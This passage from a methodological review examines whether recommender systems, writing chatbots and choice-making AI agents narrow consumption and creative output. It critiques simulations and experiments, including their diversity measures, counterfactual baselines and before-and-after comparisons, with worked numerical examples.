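If p is 0.7 and r is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35, and W's market share eventually settles at one of them. It ends at 85% in about 73% of runs and at 35% in the other 27%, where a few early purchases put the less popular product permanently ahead. W's share would be 70% without the recommender, and its average share across runs with the recommender is 71.5%. Someone who looked only at the average would think the recommender had hardly any effect, although no run ends near 70%.

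Fleder and Hosanagar then simulate 50 customers and 50 products, placed at random on a map. Customers prefer products near them but know only some of the products. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. The basic recommender suggests the product that sells best among similar customers. A second version divides each product's sales among similar customers by its total sales, so it suggests less obvious products. Each run has 200 periods without a recommender and then 200 with one, and the table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

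| | No recommender | Basic recommender | Popularity-discounted recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Different products each customer knows | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

For purchases, the paradox appears only in the last column. With the basic recommender, customers knew about more products but bought fewer different ones, so both individual and pooled diversity fell. Even in the last column, the effects are small, and the recommender made total sales less concentrated in 17% of runs. Customers bought fewer than two different products on average in 200 periods, which is hard to believe for music streaming, one of the uses Fleder and Hosanagar have in mind.

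The before-and-after comparison is sound in this simulation because customers' tastes are fixed and only a recommendation can make them aware of another product. Without a recommender, their behaviour would have stayed the same apart from chance. The result still depends on the baseline. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave customers a list of the five best-selling products instead of no suggestions, the pooled Gini coefficient was 0.85, and both recommenders spread sales more evenly than that list did.

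### Amazon and Last.fm

Barlacchi and colleagues based their simulation on real records from Amazon and Last.fm. The Amazon data cover 1,021 users and 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories such as coffee, and the Last.fm data cover 366 users and 9,254 artists. Each simulated user makes as many choices on a given day as the real person did, so heavier use can't explain differences between runs.

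The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks an item from the recommender's top 20 instead of choosing for herself. Barlacchi and colleagues set it to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. They tested eight recommenders, retrained them every month for 24 simulated months, and ran each configuration five times.

On Amazon, pooled consumption generally became more concentrated as adoption increased. With the SpectralCF recommender, the final pooled Gini coefficient was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. The average Jaccard index between users more than doubled with SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2.

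These three recommenders were already narrow before the simulated loop began. In tests on the real data, SpectralCF's suggestions covered 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4.1% and BPR 7.5%, while each of the other five covered at least 39%. If everyone spread their purchases evenly over the same 25 items, the pooled Gini coefficient would be 0.98 without any retraining. The high concentration may therefore come mostly from what these recommenders suggested at the start. Barlacchi and colleagues retrained the recommender in every run, so their results don't show how much the feedback loop added. Repeating the runs with recommenders that train only once would show how much concentration occurs without the loop.

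On Last.fm, similarity between users rose by at most about 15% from no adoption to full adoption, and it fell slightly with one recommender, ItemKNN. But in the results over time, which average all eight recommenders, higher adoption goes with slightly lower similarity. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so even the direction of the average effect on Last.fm is uncertain.

### A decline that also occurs without the recommender

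Barlacchi and colleagues' main claim is that individual diversity fell over time within each run, although it could seem greater at the end of runs with more adoption. The apparent gain was large on Last.fm, while the differences on Amazon were mild. They call such gains "illusory" and conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

They report that users' average Gini coefficient rose over the months "for all adoption rates", including zero. At a rate of zero, nobody takes any suggestions, so the recommender can't be narrowing anyone's behaviour. They also report that the coefficient rose along a similar path at every rate, and that adoption mainly affected where the path started. The invented figures below follow that pattern.

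| Adoption rate | Individual Gini in the first month | Individual Gini in the last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

The recommender's effect in the last month is −0.10, the difference between the two rows. The rise of 0.20 would have happened without it. By the paper's own measure, the gain in individual diversity is not illusory, because it remains at the end. The paper's claim that the gain is illusory rests on a before-and-after comparison, although the simulation provides the counterfactual that real platforms lack.

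The measure itself may account for part of the rise. Suppose that every month someone buys coffee and two products she has never bought before. After one month, she has bought three products once each, so the Gini coefficient over the products she has bought is 0. It rises to 0.26 after six months and 0.32 after 30, because her coffee purchases add up while she has bought every other product only once. Her behaviour has not changed, and she has now tried 61 products. Calculated over all 1,448 items, her coefficient would fall from 0.993 after six months to 0.971 after 30, which indicates broadening.

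The way simulated users choose for themselves could also make them narrower. They pick from a set of items of which 40% are their own most frequent past choices, 40% are currently popular with everyone, and 20% are random items they have never tried. The appeal of each item is

V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

Here, s is how often all users have chosen the item so far, G is the user's own Gini coefficient, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The term c, the user's average number of interactions, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect her choice. Nothing in the formula represents her taste for a particular item.

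As G rises, popular items become more appealing. Ignoring noise and the rarity bonus, and with the model's randomness setting at 1, a user with a G of 0.2 is about 2.5 times as likely to choose an item with 1,000 past choices as one with 10. If her G rises to 0.3, she is about 3.9 times as likely. Repeatedly choosing the same popular items may raise her G further, creating a feedback loop even without a recommender.

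The gain from higher adoption isn't strong evidence of broader behaviour either, since the lower coefficient with SpectralCF on Last.fm came from plays of familiar artists. An appendix plots how much of the catalogue each user has covered, but only for adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Counting the different items each user chose each month, at every adoption rate including zero, would show whether the recommender broadened or narrowed behaviour in the simulation.

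The same group had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar model, using only the Amazon data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. Both versions use the same formulas for the Gini coefficient and the appeal of an item.

### When users are still learning what they like

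*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* handles change over time more convincingly because it compares users who get recommendations at each step to users who get none. The distance between a user's successive choices shrinks over time without recommendations, but grows when she has perfect information about what she would enjoy.

The distance shrinks only if liking one item predicts liking similar ones. If the simulation has no such connection, the distance stays flat and is the same with or without recommendations. More cautious users narrow more.

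In this model, users with more varied choices are not necessarily better off. Among users who have no recommendations and don't mind risk, those with the most varied choices tend to enjoy them less. A user who dislikes an item tries something very different next, while one who likes it chooses something similar, so variety partly reflects bad luck with earlier choices.

The simulation covers 900 combinations of settings but has no feedback loop. The recommender is given at the start how much people in general value each item, and it is not updated with users' choices. The simulation can therefore show how information changes people's exploration, but not the effects of repeated retraining.

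Winecoff and colleagues compare this simulation with three others, including the one by Chaney and colleagues, and find that the four define homogenization differently. Two measure changes within each user, one measures overlap between pairs of users, and one measures both changes within users and the difference between men and women. Only some of the simulations give users biased preferences, but Winecoff and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether this explains the different results, because the simulations differ in so many other ways. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* also measures overlap between users, and its result on that measure agrees with that of Chaney and colleagues.

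### Different results from the same starting point

Feedback loops can also produce very different outcomes from identical settings. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2022) simulates users whose choices follow one model, the "teacher", and a recommender, the "student", that is trained on those choices to approximate the teacher. The student's recommendations affect the choices it is trained on next, so its errors can build up. An item's popularity varied widely from run to run. A different training method made recommendations more accurate and popularity more stable.

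A researcher who does only a handful of runs can miss this instability. In the two-product market described above, there is about a 21% chance that five runs would all end with the same product ahead, and the researcher could then conclude that only one outcome was possible. Publishing the result of every run, or at least the range, would help readers judge how much the outcome varies.

It may be much harder to predict which items become popular than how concentrated consumption becomes. Two runs of a simulation could have the same pooled Gini coefficient but entirely different popular items. So even if the popular items change from run to run, the simulation's estimate of narrowing doesn't necessarily vary as much.

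### Language models as simulated users

Some recent simulations replace the formula for users' choices with a language model that plays the part of a user. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) names two early examples, RecAgent and Agent4Rec, and describes their attempts to simulate filter bubbles as limited in depth.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran a much larger simulation, with 5,000 users choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys and games. A language model wrote a profile of each user from a real Amazon history and updated it periodically as the user made new choices. In each of 15 cycles, every user picked one item from a recommended list, and then the recommenders retrained.

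The study compares two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each item as a short sequence of codes and recommend items by generating these sequences. The generative recommenders generally kept each user's recommendations more varied, and recommendations to different users became similar more slowly. But the codes they generated could still become less varied over the cycles, though less so in larger models.

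These results concern exposure, since Yang and colleagues measure the variety of what the recommenders showed. Every user has to choose from the list, which is equivalent to an adoption rate of 1. The simulation can help a company choose between recommenders, but it doesn't show whether either kind narrows behaviour compared with people finding products for themselves.

Language models can also be poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real participants working with AI agents on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the range of real users' behaviour and that of 24 simulators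 in coding and writing tasks.

Neither study tested shopping or listening, but similar faults would matter there. Simulated shoppers who are too cooperative would accept more suggestions than real shoppers, so the simulation would exaggerate the recommender's influence. If they are also too alike, their choices will overlap heavily before they see any recommendations, and the simulation may understate how much the recommender makes people converge.

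### Tests for a simulation

The evidence a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two examples. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to find out what a proposed dam would do, and calibrated it with measurements from the real bay. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is far less realistic, but it shows that a single preference among individuals can by itself produce segregated neighbourhoods. A recommender simulation can be as unrealistic as Schelling's model if it only demonstrates a mechanism, but it needs to match a real system's users if it estimates how much that system has narrowed behaviour.

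The table compares four simulations on four tests.

| Simulation | Run without the system | Fit to real behaviour | Other choice models | Effects over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | Yes | Tuned to real sales concentration | Yes, including variety seeking | Before and after only |
| Chaney and colleagues | Random order only | Attention to list position resembles real clicks | Other position discounts | Yes |
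| *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* | Yes | Reproduces the pattern of an earlier finding | Different levels of caution | Yes |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Yes | Starts from real records | No | Yes |

A run without the system should use the same users, catalogue and number of choices as the other runs. The users' choices without the system also have to be believable, because if they keep returning to what they already know, almost any recommender will seem to broaden their behaviour. A claim about the feedback loop also requires a comparison with a recommender that is trained only once.

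Fitting a simulation to one real number is weak evidence that it is realistic. Fleder and Hosanagar adjusted how strongly customers prefer nearby products until the pooled Gini coefficient reached 0.72, in line with published estimates of about 0.70 for clothing, 0.72 for debut albums and 0.75 for books. Because they tuned the simulation to produce this match, the match doesn't make the number of different products each customer buys any more plausible. A better test would compare the simulation with data that weren't used to set it up.

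Barlacchi and colleagues could run such a test, because their datasets include what the same people actually chose during the simulated months. The simulation should reproduce how many different items people chose, how often they repeated them and how much their choices overlapped. Real Amazon customers also saw recommendations, so the run with no adoption doesn't have to match these data. But if the simulation doesn't come close at any adoption rate, the choice model is probably wrong.

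Researchers should also check how simulated users respond when the system changes. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users with people's actions in web shopping and with past randomised tests of food recommendations. Simulated users with a realistic daily-life context behaved more like people. But a simulation that correctly predicts which recommender gets more clicks could still be wrong about variety, so it also needs to match the changes in diversity and overlap seen in randomised tests.

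Changing the choice model can reverse a result. When Fleder and Hosanagar made customers strongly prefer products they had not bought recently, the popularity-discounted recommender's effect on the pooled Gini coefficient changed from +0.02 to −0.03. The basic recommender's effect fell from +0.09 to +0.05 but stayed positive, so the finding that it concentrates sales is more robust. A useful check on Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation would be to give each user fixed personal tastes and see whether individual diversity still falls when nobody uses the recommender.

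Results over time are most useful when reported as month-by-month differences from the run without the system. If the difference is still growing when the simulation stops, the final figure depends on the length of the simulation. On Amazon, concentration at high adoption rates rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so extending those runs beyond 24 months would probably change the pooled results less than the first few months did.

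## Writing assistants, chatbots and agents that choose for people

When people choose songs or products from a catalogue, a researcher can count how many items two of them share. Texts are harder to compare, because two people hardly ever write exactly the same thing. Azad and Baten asked 95 people for slogans for a new smartphone and got 659, of which 650 were unique. The Jaccard index between these people's slogans would be close to zero even if a chatbot had led all of them to build their slogans around the same idea.

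It is also less clear how much of a text is the person's own work. A listener either plays a recommended song or doesn't, but a writer may copy a chatbot's draft, rewrite most of it, or take a single idea from it. The fall in variance in published writing since ChatGPT's release could reflect any mixture of these. An agent chooses for the person, so her booking history may include restaurants she never considered. Samples of a model's output or an agent's choices therefore don't show how people behave with the system, so researchers need to observe people using it.

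### Distances between texts

Most studies compare texts through embeddings. These work like the song embeddings behind the GS-score, except that two vectors point in similar directions when the texts have related content. If every vector has a length of 1, as in Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, the cosine distance between two texts with vectors u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − u · v

The product u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The mean pairwise cosine distance is the average distance over all pairs of texts in a group. A fall in this average indicates convergence.

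Suppose three people each write a slogan for an umbrella, first alone and then with a chatbot, and an embedding model represents each slogan as two numbers.

| Writer | Alone | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ben | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Cat | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

For Ann and Ben's first slogans, u · v is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0.4 for Ann and Cat and 0.04 for Ben and Cat, so the mean is 0.21. With the chatbot, the three distances are 0.04, 0.2 and 0.064, and the mean is 0.10, about half what it was before.

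The size of such a change depends on the embedding model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) compared the same texts using seven embedding models. In one comparison, access to a chatbot raised the average similarity between texts by 0.060, 0.117 and 0.202 according to three of the models. Raw distances from studies that used different embedding models are therefore not comparable.

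Embedding distance also doesn't distinguish differences in wording from differences in ideas. Suppose ten people invent ten different plots and ask a chatbot to polish their prose. Their stories may move closer together because they now share a style. If ten other people take the same plot from a chatbot and each write it in their own way, their stories may move closer together by the same amount, even though only the second group has lost its variety of ideas.

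Measuring shared words and phrases can help narrow down why texts are similar. In a story-writing experiment by Jo and Raghavan, chatbot users' final stories shared no more wording than those of people who wrote alone, but their embeddings were closer together in most comparisons. Jo and Raghavan suggest that people varied the wording while narrative structure and style remained more alike. The embeddings don't show how much of the remaining similarity comes from each.

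### The overlap people have anyway

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, an early study of this question, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that people who could get ideas from AI produced better work individually, but their work was more alike. Some overlap would have occurred without AI. For example, one of the writing prompts that Azad and Baten use is for a story of at most 100 words about a parachute that isn't opening, and the stories from the 32 people who answered it were almost bound to be similar.

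Azad and Baten propose a way to estimate, before anyone uses a model, how much similarity it would add to this ordinary overlap. They first calculate the average similarity between pairs of people's answers, κ_H, and between pairs of the model's answers to the same task, κ_A. They call this similarity crowding. For embeddings, they use (1 + cos)/2, so two texts with vectors at right angles have a crowding of 0.5. The excess crowding is

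Δ = max(0, κ_A − κ_H)

and the human-relative diversity ratio is

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

With this embedding measure, ρ is the mean cosine distance between the model's answers divided by the mean distance between people's. If ρ is 1 or more, the model's answers are at least as varied as people's, and Δ is zero. For the smartphone slogans, average crowding was 0.60 for people's slogans and 0.93 for GPT-5.4's. Δ was therefore 0.33 and ρ was 0.18, which means GPT-5.4's slogans were on average less than a fifth as far apart as people's.

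The human answers came from 87 people who wrote short stories on Reddit, 109 people who thought of unusual uses for five everyday objects, and the 95 slogan writers. Azad and Baten collected 50 answers from each of three models for every story prompt, object and slogan task. The table shows the ratio for whole texts and for two measures that focus more on ideas.

| Task and measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
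|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans, whole text | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Stories, whole text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stories, one-sentence plot summaries | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Unusual uses, whole text | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Unusual uses, same concept or not | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

For whole texts, every ratio was significantly below 1. The least varied model differed across tasks, so a developer can't assume that a result for slogans also applies to stories.

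Comparing plot summaries removes much of the influence of style, and the ratios for stories then rise but stay below 1. The models therefore seem to repeat plots as well as phrasing. However, GPT-5.4 wrote all the summaries, and it may have made the plots look more alike than they are by describing different plots in similar terms.

For unusual uses, another language model sorted the answers into concepts, so that "a doorstop" and "something to hold a door open" would count as the same idea. The ratios are much closer to 1 on this measure, but a model can have a ratio near 1 and still repeat ideas far more often than people do. If two people's ideas matched 2% of the time and two of a model's ideas matched 15% of the time, the ratio would be 0.85/0.98, or 0.87. That would suggest a small loss of diversity, even though matches would be more than seven times as common. For a measure of this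 kind, the two match probabilities are more informative than the ratio.

The procedure may also exaggerate how narrow the models are. Each model received the same request 50 times, while the human answers came from many different people. When Azad and Baten told the models to answer as people with various personality profiles, the ratio rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it rose from 0.18 to 0.93. Real users also phrase their requests differently and add details of their own, so 0.18 could be far too low. The slogan writers also produced about seven slogans each in three minutes, and the analysis drew one at random. A person's sixth slogan may be less obvious than her first, but the models gave only one answer per request.

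Azad and Baten go on to estimate what excess crowding would cost users. If X other people use the same model, they assume that a user loses this share of the value of being distinctive:

1 − e^(−XΔ)

With an excess of 0.132, as for Claude Sonnet 4.5's slogans, the formula gives a loss of 73% with ten other users and 96% with 25. These percentages depend on treating Δ as the chance that one other user's text makes a given user's text redundant. An embedding similarity that is 0.132 higher doesn't mean that 13.2% of pairs are redundant, so the percentages are not forecasts. The formula also implies that almost any excess removes nearly all the value for each user of a popular model. With an excess of only 0.001 and 10,000 other users, a user would lose more than 99.99% of the value.

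### What people do with a chatbot's drafts

Samples from a model can predict people's texts only if people use its output in a predictable way. Azad and Baten acknowledge that the interface and the user's expertise and editing all affect the final text. Jo and Raghavan recorded both the chatbot's drafts and the texts people submitted, so their experiments show how large these effects can be.

In the first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 wrote a pitch of 100–125 words for a digital camera. Jo and Raghavan randomly gave half the participants a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of all participants that bonuses would go to the most original entries, and the other half that bonuses would depend on technical quality. Earlier experiments had mostly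 given people little reason to stand out, so their participants may have accepted the first suggestion to finish quickly.

The table shows how much more similar the camera pitches were with the chatbot than without it, according to one widely used embedding model.

| Reward | First full drafts from the chatbot | Final pitches | Share of the excess that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |
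| Originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |

Both groups used the same model, and its drafts were about equally alike in each. In the final pitches, however, the excess convergence was almost four times as large among people rewarded for technical quality as in the other group. The difference therefore arose mainly from what people did with the drafts, and a researcher who had seen only the drafts would not have predicted it.

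Jo and Raghavan also calculate how much of the chatbot's effect the originality reward offset. If E_T is the excess similarity under the technical-quality reward and E_O is the excess under the originality reward, the offset is

1 − E_O / E_T

For the figures in the table, the offset is 1 − 0.030/0.117, or about 74%. An offset of 0% would mean that the reward did not change the chatbot's effect, and 100% would mean that, among people rewarded for originality, chatbot users' pitches were as varied as those of people who wrote alone.

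| Embedding model | Offset in the pitch experiment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 74% | 39% to 109% |
| all-mpnet-base | 79% | 39% to 119% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 68% | 28% to 108% |
| embeddinggemma | 66% | 15% to 118% |
| STAR (style) | 28% | −27% to 82% |
| Style-Embedding (style) | 8% | −71% to 87% |

The offset was above zero on all four general-purpose embeddings, but it could have been anywhere from a modest share of the effect to all of it. In the smaller story experiment, the estimates ranged from 11% to 43%, with margins of error of around 80 to 100 percentage points, so there may have been no offset.

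The two style embeddings give much lower estimates because the originality reward made both groups vary their style more. Similarity measured with Style-Embedding fell by 0.128 among chatbot users and by 0.112 among people who wrote alone, so the gap between them hardly changed. The reward mostly affected how everybody wrote, but an analyst who looked only at the chatbot users would have concluded that it countered the chatbot's effect on style.

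The offset also depends on the technical-quality reward, which encouraged participants to include the camera's specifications accurately and so probably made their pitches more alike. No group wrote without a reward, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rewarding originality and rewarding conformity to a rubric. It does show that estimates of convergence from experiments with one kind of reward may not apply to people with other incentives, such as applicants to a competitive university.

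People rewarded for originality still used the chatbot but copied less from it. In the pitch experiment, Jo and Raghavan could trace a median of 67% of a participant's text to the chatbot with the originality reward and 87% with the technical-quality reward. In the story experiment, people who copied little wrote stories about as varied as those of people without the chatbot. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised ones because participants chose how much to copy, and confident writers with unusual ideas may have copied less.

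### Collective diversity as adoption spreads

An experiment that compares a group with a chatbot to a group without one covers only the two extremes of adoption. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, estimate what happens in between. If a share x of people use an assistant, the average dissimilarity over all pairs of texts is

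D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_C + 2x(1 − x) D_HC

D_H is the average dissimilarity between two texts written without the assistant, D_C between two texts written with it, and D_HC between one text of each kind. The three weights are the shares of pairs in which neither writer, both writers, and only one writer used the assistant.

If D_H is 0.60, D_C is 0.40 and D_HC is 0.65, assisted texts are quite similar to one another but differ from what people write alone.

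| Share using the assistant | Average dissimilarity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

At first, the assistant adds a new kind of text, which offsets the similarity among its few users. As adoption spreads, more pairs of people both use the assistant, and diversity falls. A pilot with a quarter of the population would show a slight increase in diversity, even though full adoption would reduce it by a third.

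Nguyen and colleagues estimated the three quantities from 2,200 one-sentence scientific hypotheses and 2,200 very short stories. People wrote some alone and others with an AI agent. Depending on the version, the agent supplied ideas, wrote a draft for the person to edit, or finished the person's draft. The researchers also generated answers directly from the agent to represent users who simply copy its output.

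With a single model, diversity fell most steeply when users copied its answers, and less when people and the agent both contributed. When the agent supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, diversity at full adoption was higher than without AI for hypotheses and slightly lower for stories. When people supplied the ideas and the agent wrote the answers, diversity was lower for both tasks. An agent that drew on several models and personas generally preserved more diversity, and in several cases diversity peaked at partial adoption, as in the example above.

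A smaller study in the same paper used two of the hypothesis tasks and GPT-5.4 as the single model. Three people who didn't know where the answers came from sorted batches of 20 into groups that expressed the same or a very similar hypothesis. Their groupings are a direct check on whether the embedding measure reflects differences in ideas.

| How the answers were produced | Embedding diversity relative to people alone | Average number of distinct hypotheses in 20 answers |
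|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| One model alone | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Ten models with personas, alone | 0.95 | 7.2 |
| People using ideas from one model | 0.98 | 7.7 |
| People using ideas from ten models with personas | 1.05 | 8.5 |

The embedding measure and the human sorting rank the five conditions in the same order, except that they swap people alone and people using ideas from one model, which are nearly tied on both measures. Across the ten batches, the correlation between the two measures was 0.98, though the two batches from one model alone are so far below the others that they probably account for much of it. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was still 0.92. This is good evidence that embeddings can capture differences in ideas when every answer is a single sentence. The agreement could be weaker for longer texts, where style has more room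 to vary.

The table also shows that samples from a model can be a poor predictor of what people will produce with it. GPT-5.4's answers were a third as diverse as people's, but answers from people who used its ideas were almost exactly as diverse as answers from people who worked alone. The model's samples would have been a good predictor only for users who copied its answers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested more formally whether such samples help. They fitted three formulas to nine of the agent's ten versions, used each formula to predict diversity for the remaining version, and repeated this until every version had been left out once. The simplest formula used only the diversity of people working alone and how diversity usually changes with adoption, and its average error was 0.031. Adding the diversity of the agent's own answers and their distance from people's answers reduced the error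 to 0.022. Adding an estimate of how strongly the agent influences the final text reduced it to 0.016.

Samples from a model are useful, but researchers also need to know how people will use the model. Nguyen and colleagues estimated an agent's influence from data on people who had used another agent in the same way, for example by editing its drafts. A developer could do the same for a new model, but only with data from real users of an earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues' model also suggests that the distance between the agent's answers and people's own answers matters more than how varied the agent's answers are. The measure of excess crowding leaves this distance out, although a researcher could calculate it from the same samples.

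The formula for D(x) relies on two assumptions. The first is that people who choose to use an assistant would otherwise write like those who don't. In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues let participants choose whether to accept help, and between 50% and 67% did. Diversity was close to what the formula predicted. For instance, it was 0.94 against a predicted 0.91 when people edited the agent's drafts. The second assumption is that people without the assistant write the same way however many others use it. The experiment couldn't test this because participants worked separately. If people who never use a chatbot pick up its phrases or ideas from those who do, D_H and D_HC will change as adoption spreads, which will change the whole curve.

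### When an agent makes the choice

Matz, Horton and Goethals (2025) compared about 110,000 real choices by some 1,000 social media users in the United States with choices that AI agents made on their behalf. A generic agent, which had no information about the person, made each person's choices less distinct from other people's. A personalised agent, which had such information, reduced this distinctiveness less but reduced the variety of each person's choices more.

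An invented example shows how this trade-off can arise. Four people each follow two accounts that none of the others follow. A generic agent picks the same two popular accounts for everyone. A personalised agent picks only each person's favourite account.

| Who chooses | Accounts per person | Number of distinct tastes | Accounts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Generic agent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
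| Personalised agent | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The generic agent makes everyone's choices converge completely without narrowing any one person's range, while the personalised agent halves each person's range but doesn't make people alike. The agents that Matz and colleagues tested were less extreme, though even the personalised one made people less distinct than their own choices did. Spotify's podcast experiment showed a similar contrast between personalised and popular suggestions.

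The study measured the agents' choices, not a change in people's behaviour. It shows what these choices would look like if people delegated all of them and never overruled the agent. Someone who delegates 20 of every 100 choices and rejects half of the agent's picks lets the agent decide only ten. They may also delegate the choices they care about least and keep exploring in the areas that matter to them. Algorithmic confounding probably affects the human baseline too, since social media platforms recommend content to their users.

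When people delegate, the agent's choices have consequences even if nobody's tastes change. If a million agents book the same few restaurants, those restaurants fill up and others lose customers. Measures of pooled diversity should therefore include agents' choices. To support claims about people's own behaviour, a platform would need to log who made each choice, whether the person saw any alternatives, and whether they changed the agent's pick. Researchers could then randomly offer some people an agent and compare the two groups twice, once on all choices and once on only the kinds of choice that neither group could delegate. Comparing only the choices people kept for themselves would be misleading, because those with an agent might delegate their routine purchases, which would make their remaining choices look more varied.

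A University of Copenhagen study from September 2026 is further removed from human behaviour because it measures the answers of 27 language models on 155 topics. It can show the variety of information someone might get by asking these models. To find out whether people's knowledge or writing had narrowed, researchers would also need to know which questions people ask, what else they read on the topic, and what they would have read if they had not asked a chatbot.

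## Separating the system's part from the person's own choice

When someone picks a film from a recommender's list or edits a chatbot's draft, both the person and the system shape the result. A researcher who has shown that a system narrowed behaviour may therefore still need to find out how much of the narrowing came from what the system offered and how much from what people chose. The researcher can also ask whether those people would endorse the result.

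### Available, shown and chosen items

One method compares the items available to a person, the items the system showed her and the items she chose. *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?* (2020), a book chapter, describes a 2015 study of this kind by three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. They studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their political ideology. At each stage, they calculated the share of news stories that were cross-cutting, meaning that their perspective differed from the user's.

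| News stories | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the user's feed | 22% | 34% |
| Clicked by the user | 21% | 30% |

For liberals, the share falls by 21 percentage points because of who their friends are, 2 because of the feed's ranking and 1 because of what they click. For conservatives, the same three factors lower it by 5, 1 and 4 points. The chapter concludes that the ranking makes the filter bubble worse, "but not by much".

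The chapter acknowledges that critics may distrust a study by Facebook's own staff. The split also has weaknesses that don't depend on who carried it out. Facebook suggests friends, so the first fall isn't entirely due to users' own choices. People who state their politics on Facebook may also have more partisan friends than other users.

A more basic problem is that the split doesn't show what people would have read without the ranking. Suppose a user's friends share 100 stories, 40 of them cross-cutting. If she saw them all, she would click 25, of which 5 would be cross-cutting, or 20%. A feed that predicts her interests perfectly shows her only those 25, and she clicks every one. According to the split, the feed cut the cross-cutting share from 40% to 20% and her own choices had no effect, although she read the same 25 stories she would have read without it. Sharma and colleagues make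 a similar criticism of estimates that recommenders generate 10–30% of a website's activity, which count every click on a recommendation as caused by the recommender. The split can also err in the other direction. If the feed includes every story but puts the cross-cutting ones at the bottom, where she rarely looks, the split attributes the effect of the ranking to her own choices.

When a researcher compares two periods, the part of the change attributed to the system also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a site used to show someone 50 news stories and 50 sports stories, and she clicked 10% of each. A new recommender shows her 80 news stories and 20 sports stories, and she now clicks 10% of the news but only 5% of the sports. The sports share of her clicks has fallen from 50% to 11%. Changing only what the site shows would lower it to 20%, so the site seems responsible for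 30 of the 39 points. But if her click rates are changed first, the share falls to 33%, and the site seems responsible for the remaining 22 points. Neither order is more correct, so a researcher should report both.

The system's part sometimes depends so heavily on people's tastes that no single split makes sense. In the chapter's simulation, users belong to two groups whose tastes either overlap or lie at opposite extremes. One recommender suggests the most popular item among the ten users most similar to the person. The other picks an item at random, with popular items more likely. The table shows how much the groups have in common. Users are linked if they have an item in common, and the measure is the share of all links that connect the two groups.

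| Recommender | Overlapping tastes | Opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular item | 44% | 43% |
| Random item, weighted by popularity | 47% | 13% |

Opposed tastes reduce the share by 1 point with the first recommender and by 34 points with the second. Switching from the first recommender to the second moves the groups far apart when their tastes are opposed, but brings them slightly closer together in the other population.

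People may also reject a wider range when a system offers it. The chapter describes an experiment on a Chilean Twitter service in which an algorithm showed people more politically varied accounts, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions than of those from an algorithm that favoured similar accounts.

A researcher can apply the split to narrowing by calculating the effective number of categories at each stage, using samples of equal size. Randomising what people see and recording what they choose would give better evidence of the system's part.

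### Bots that copy a real user

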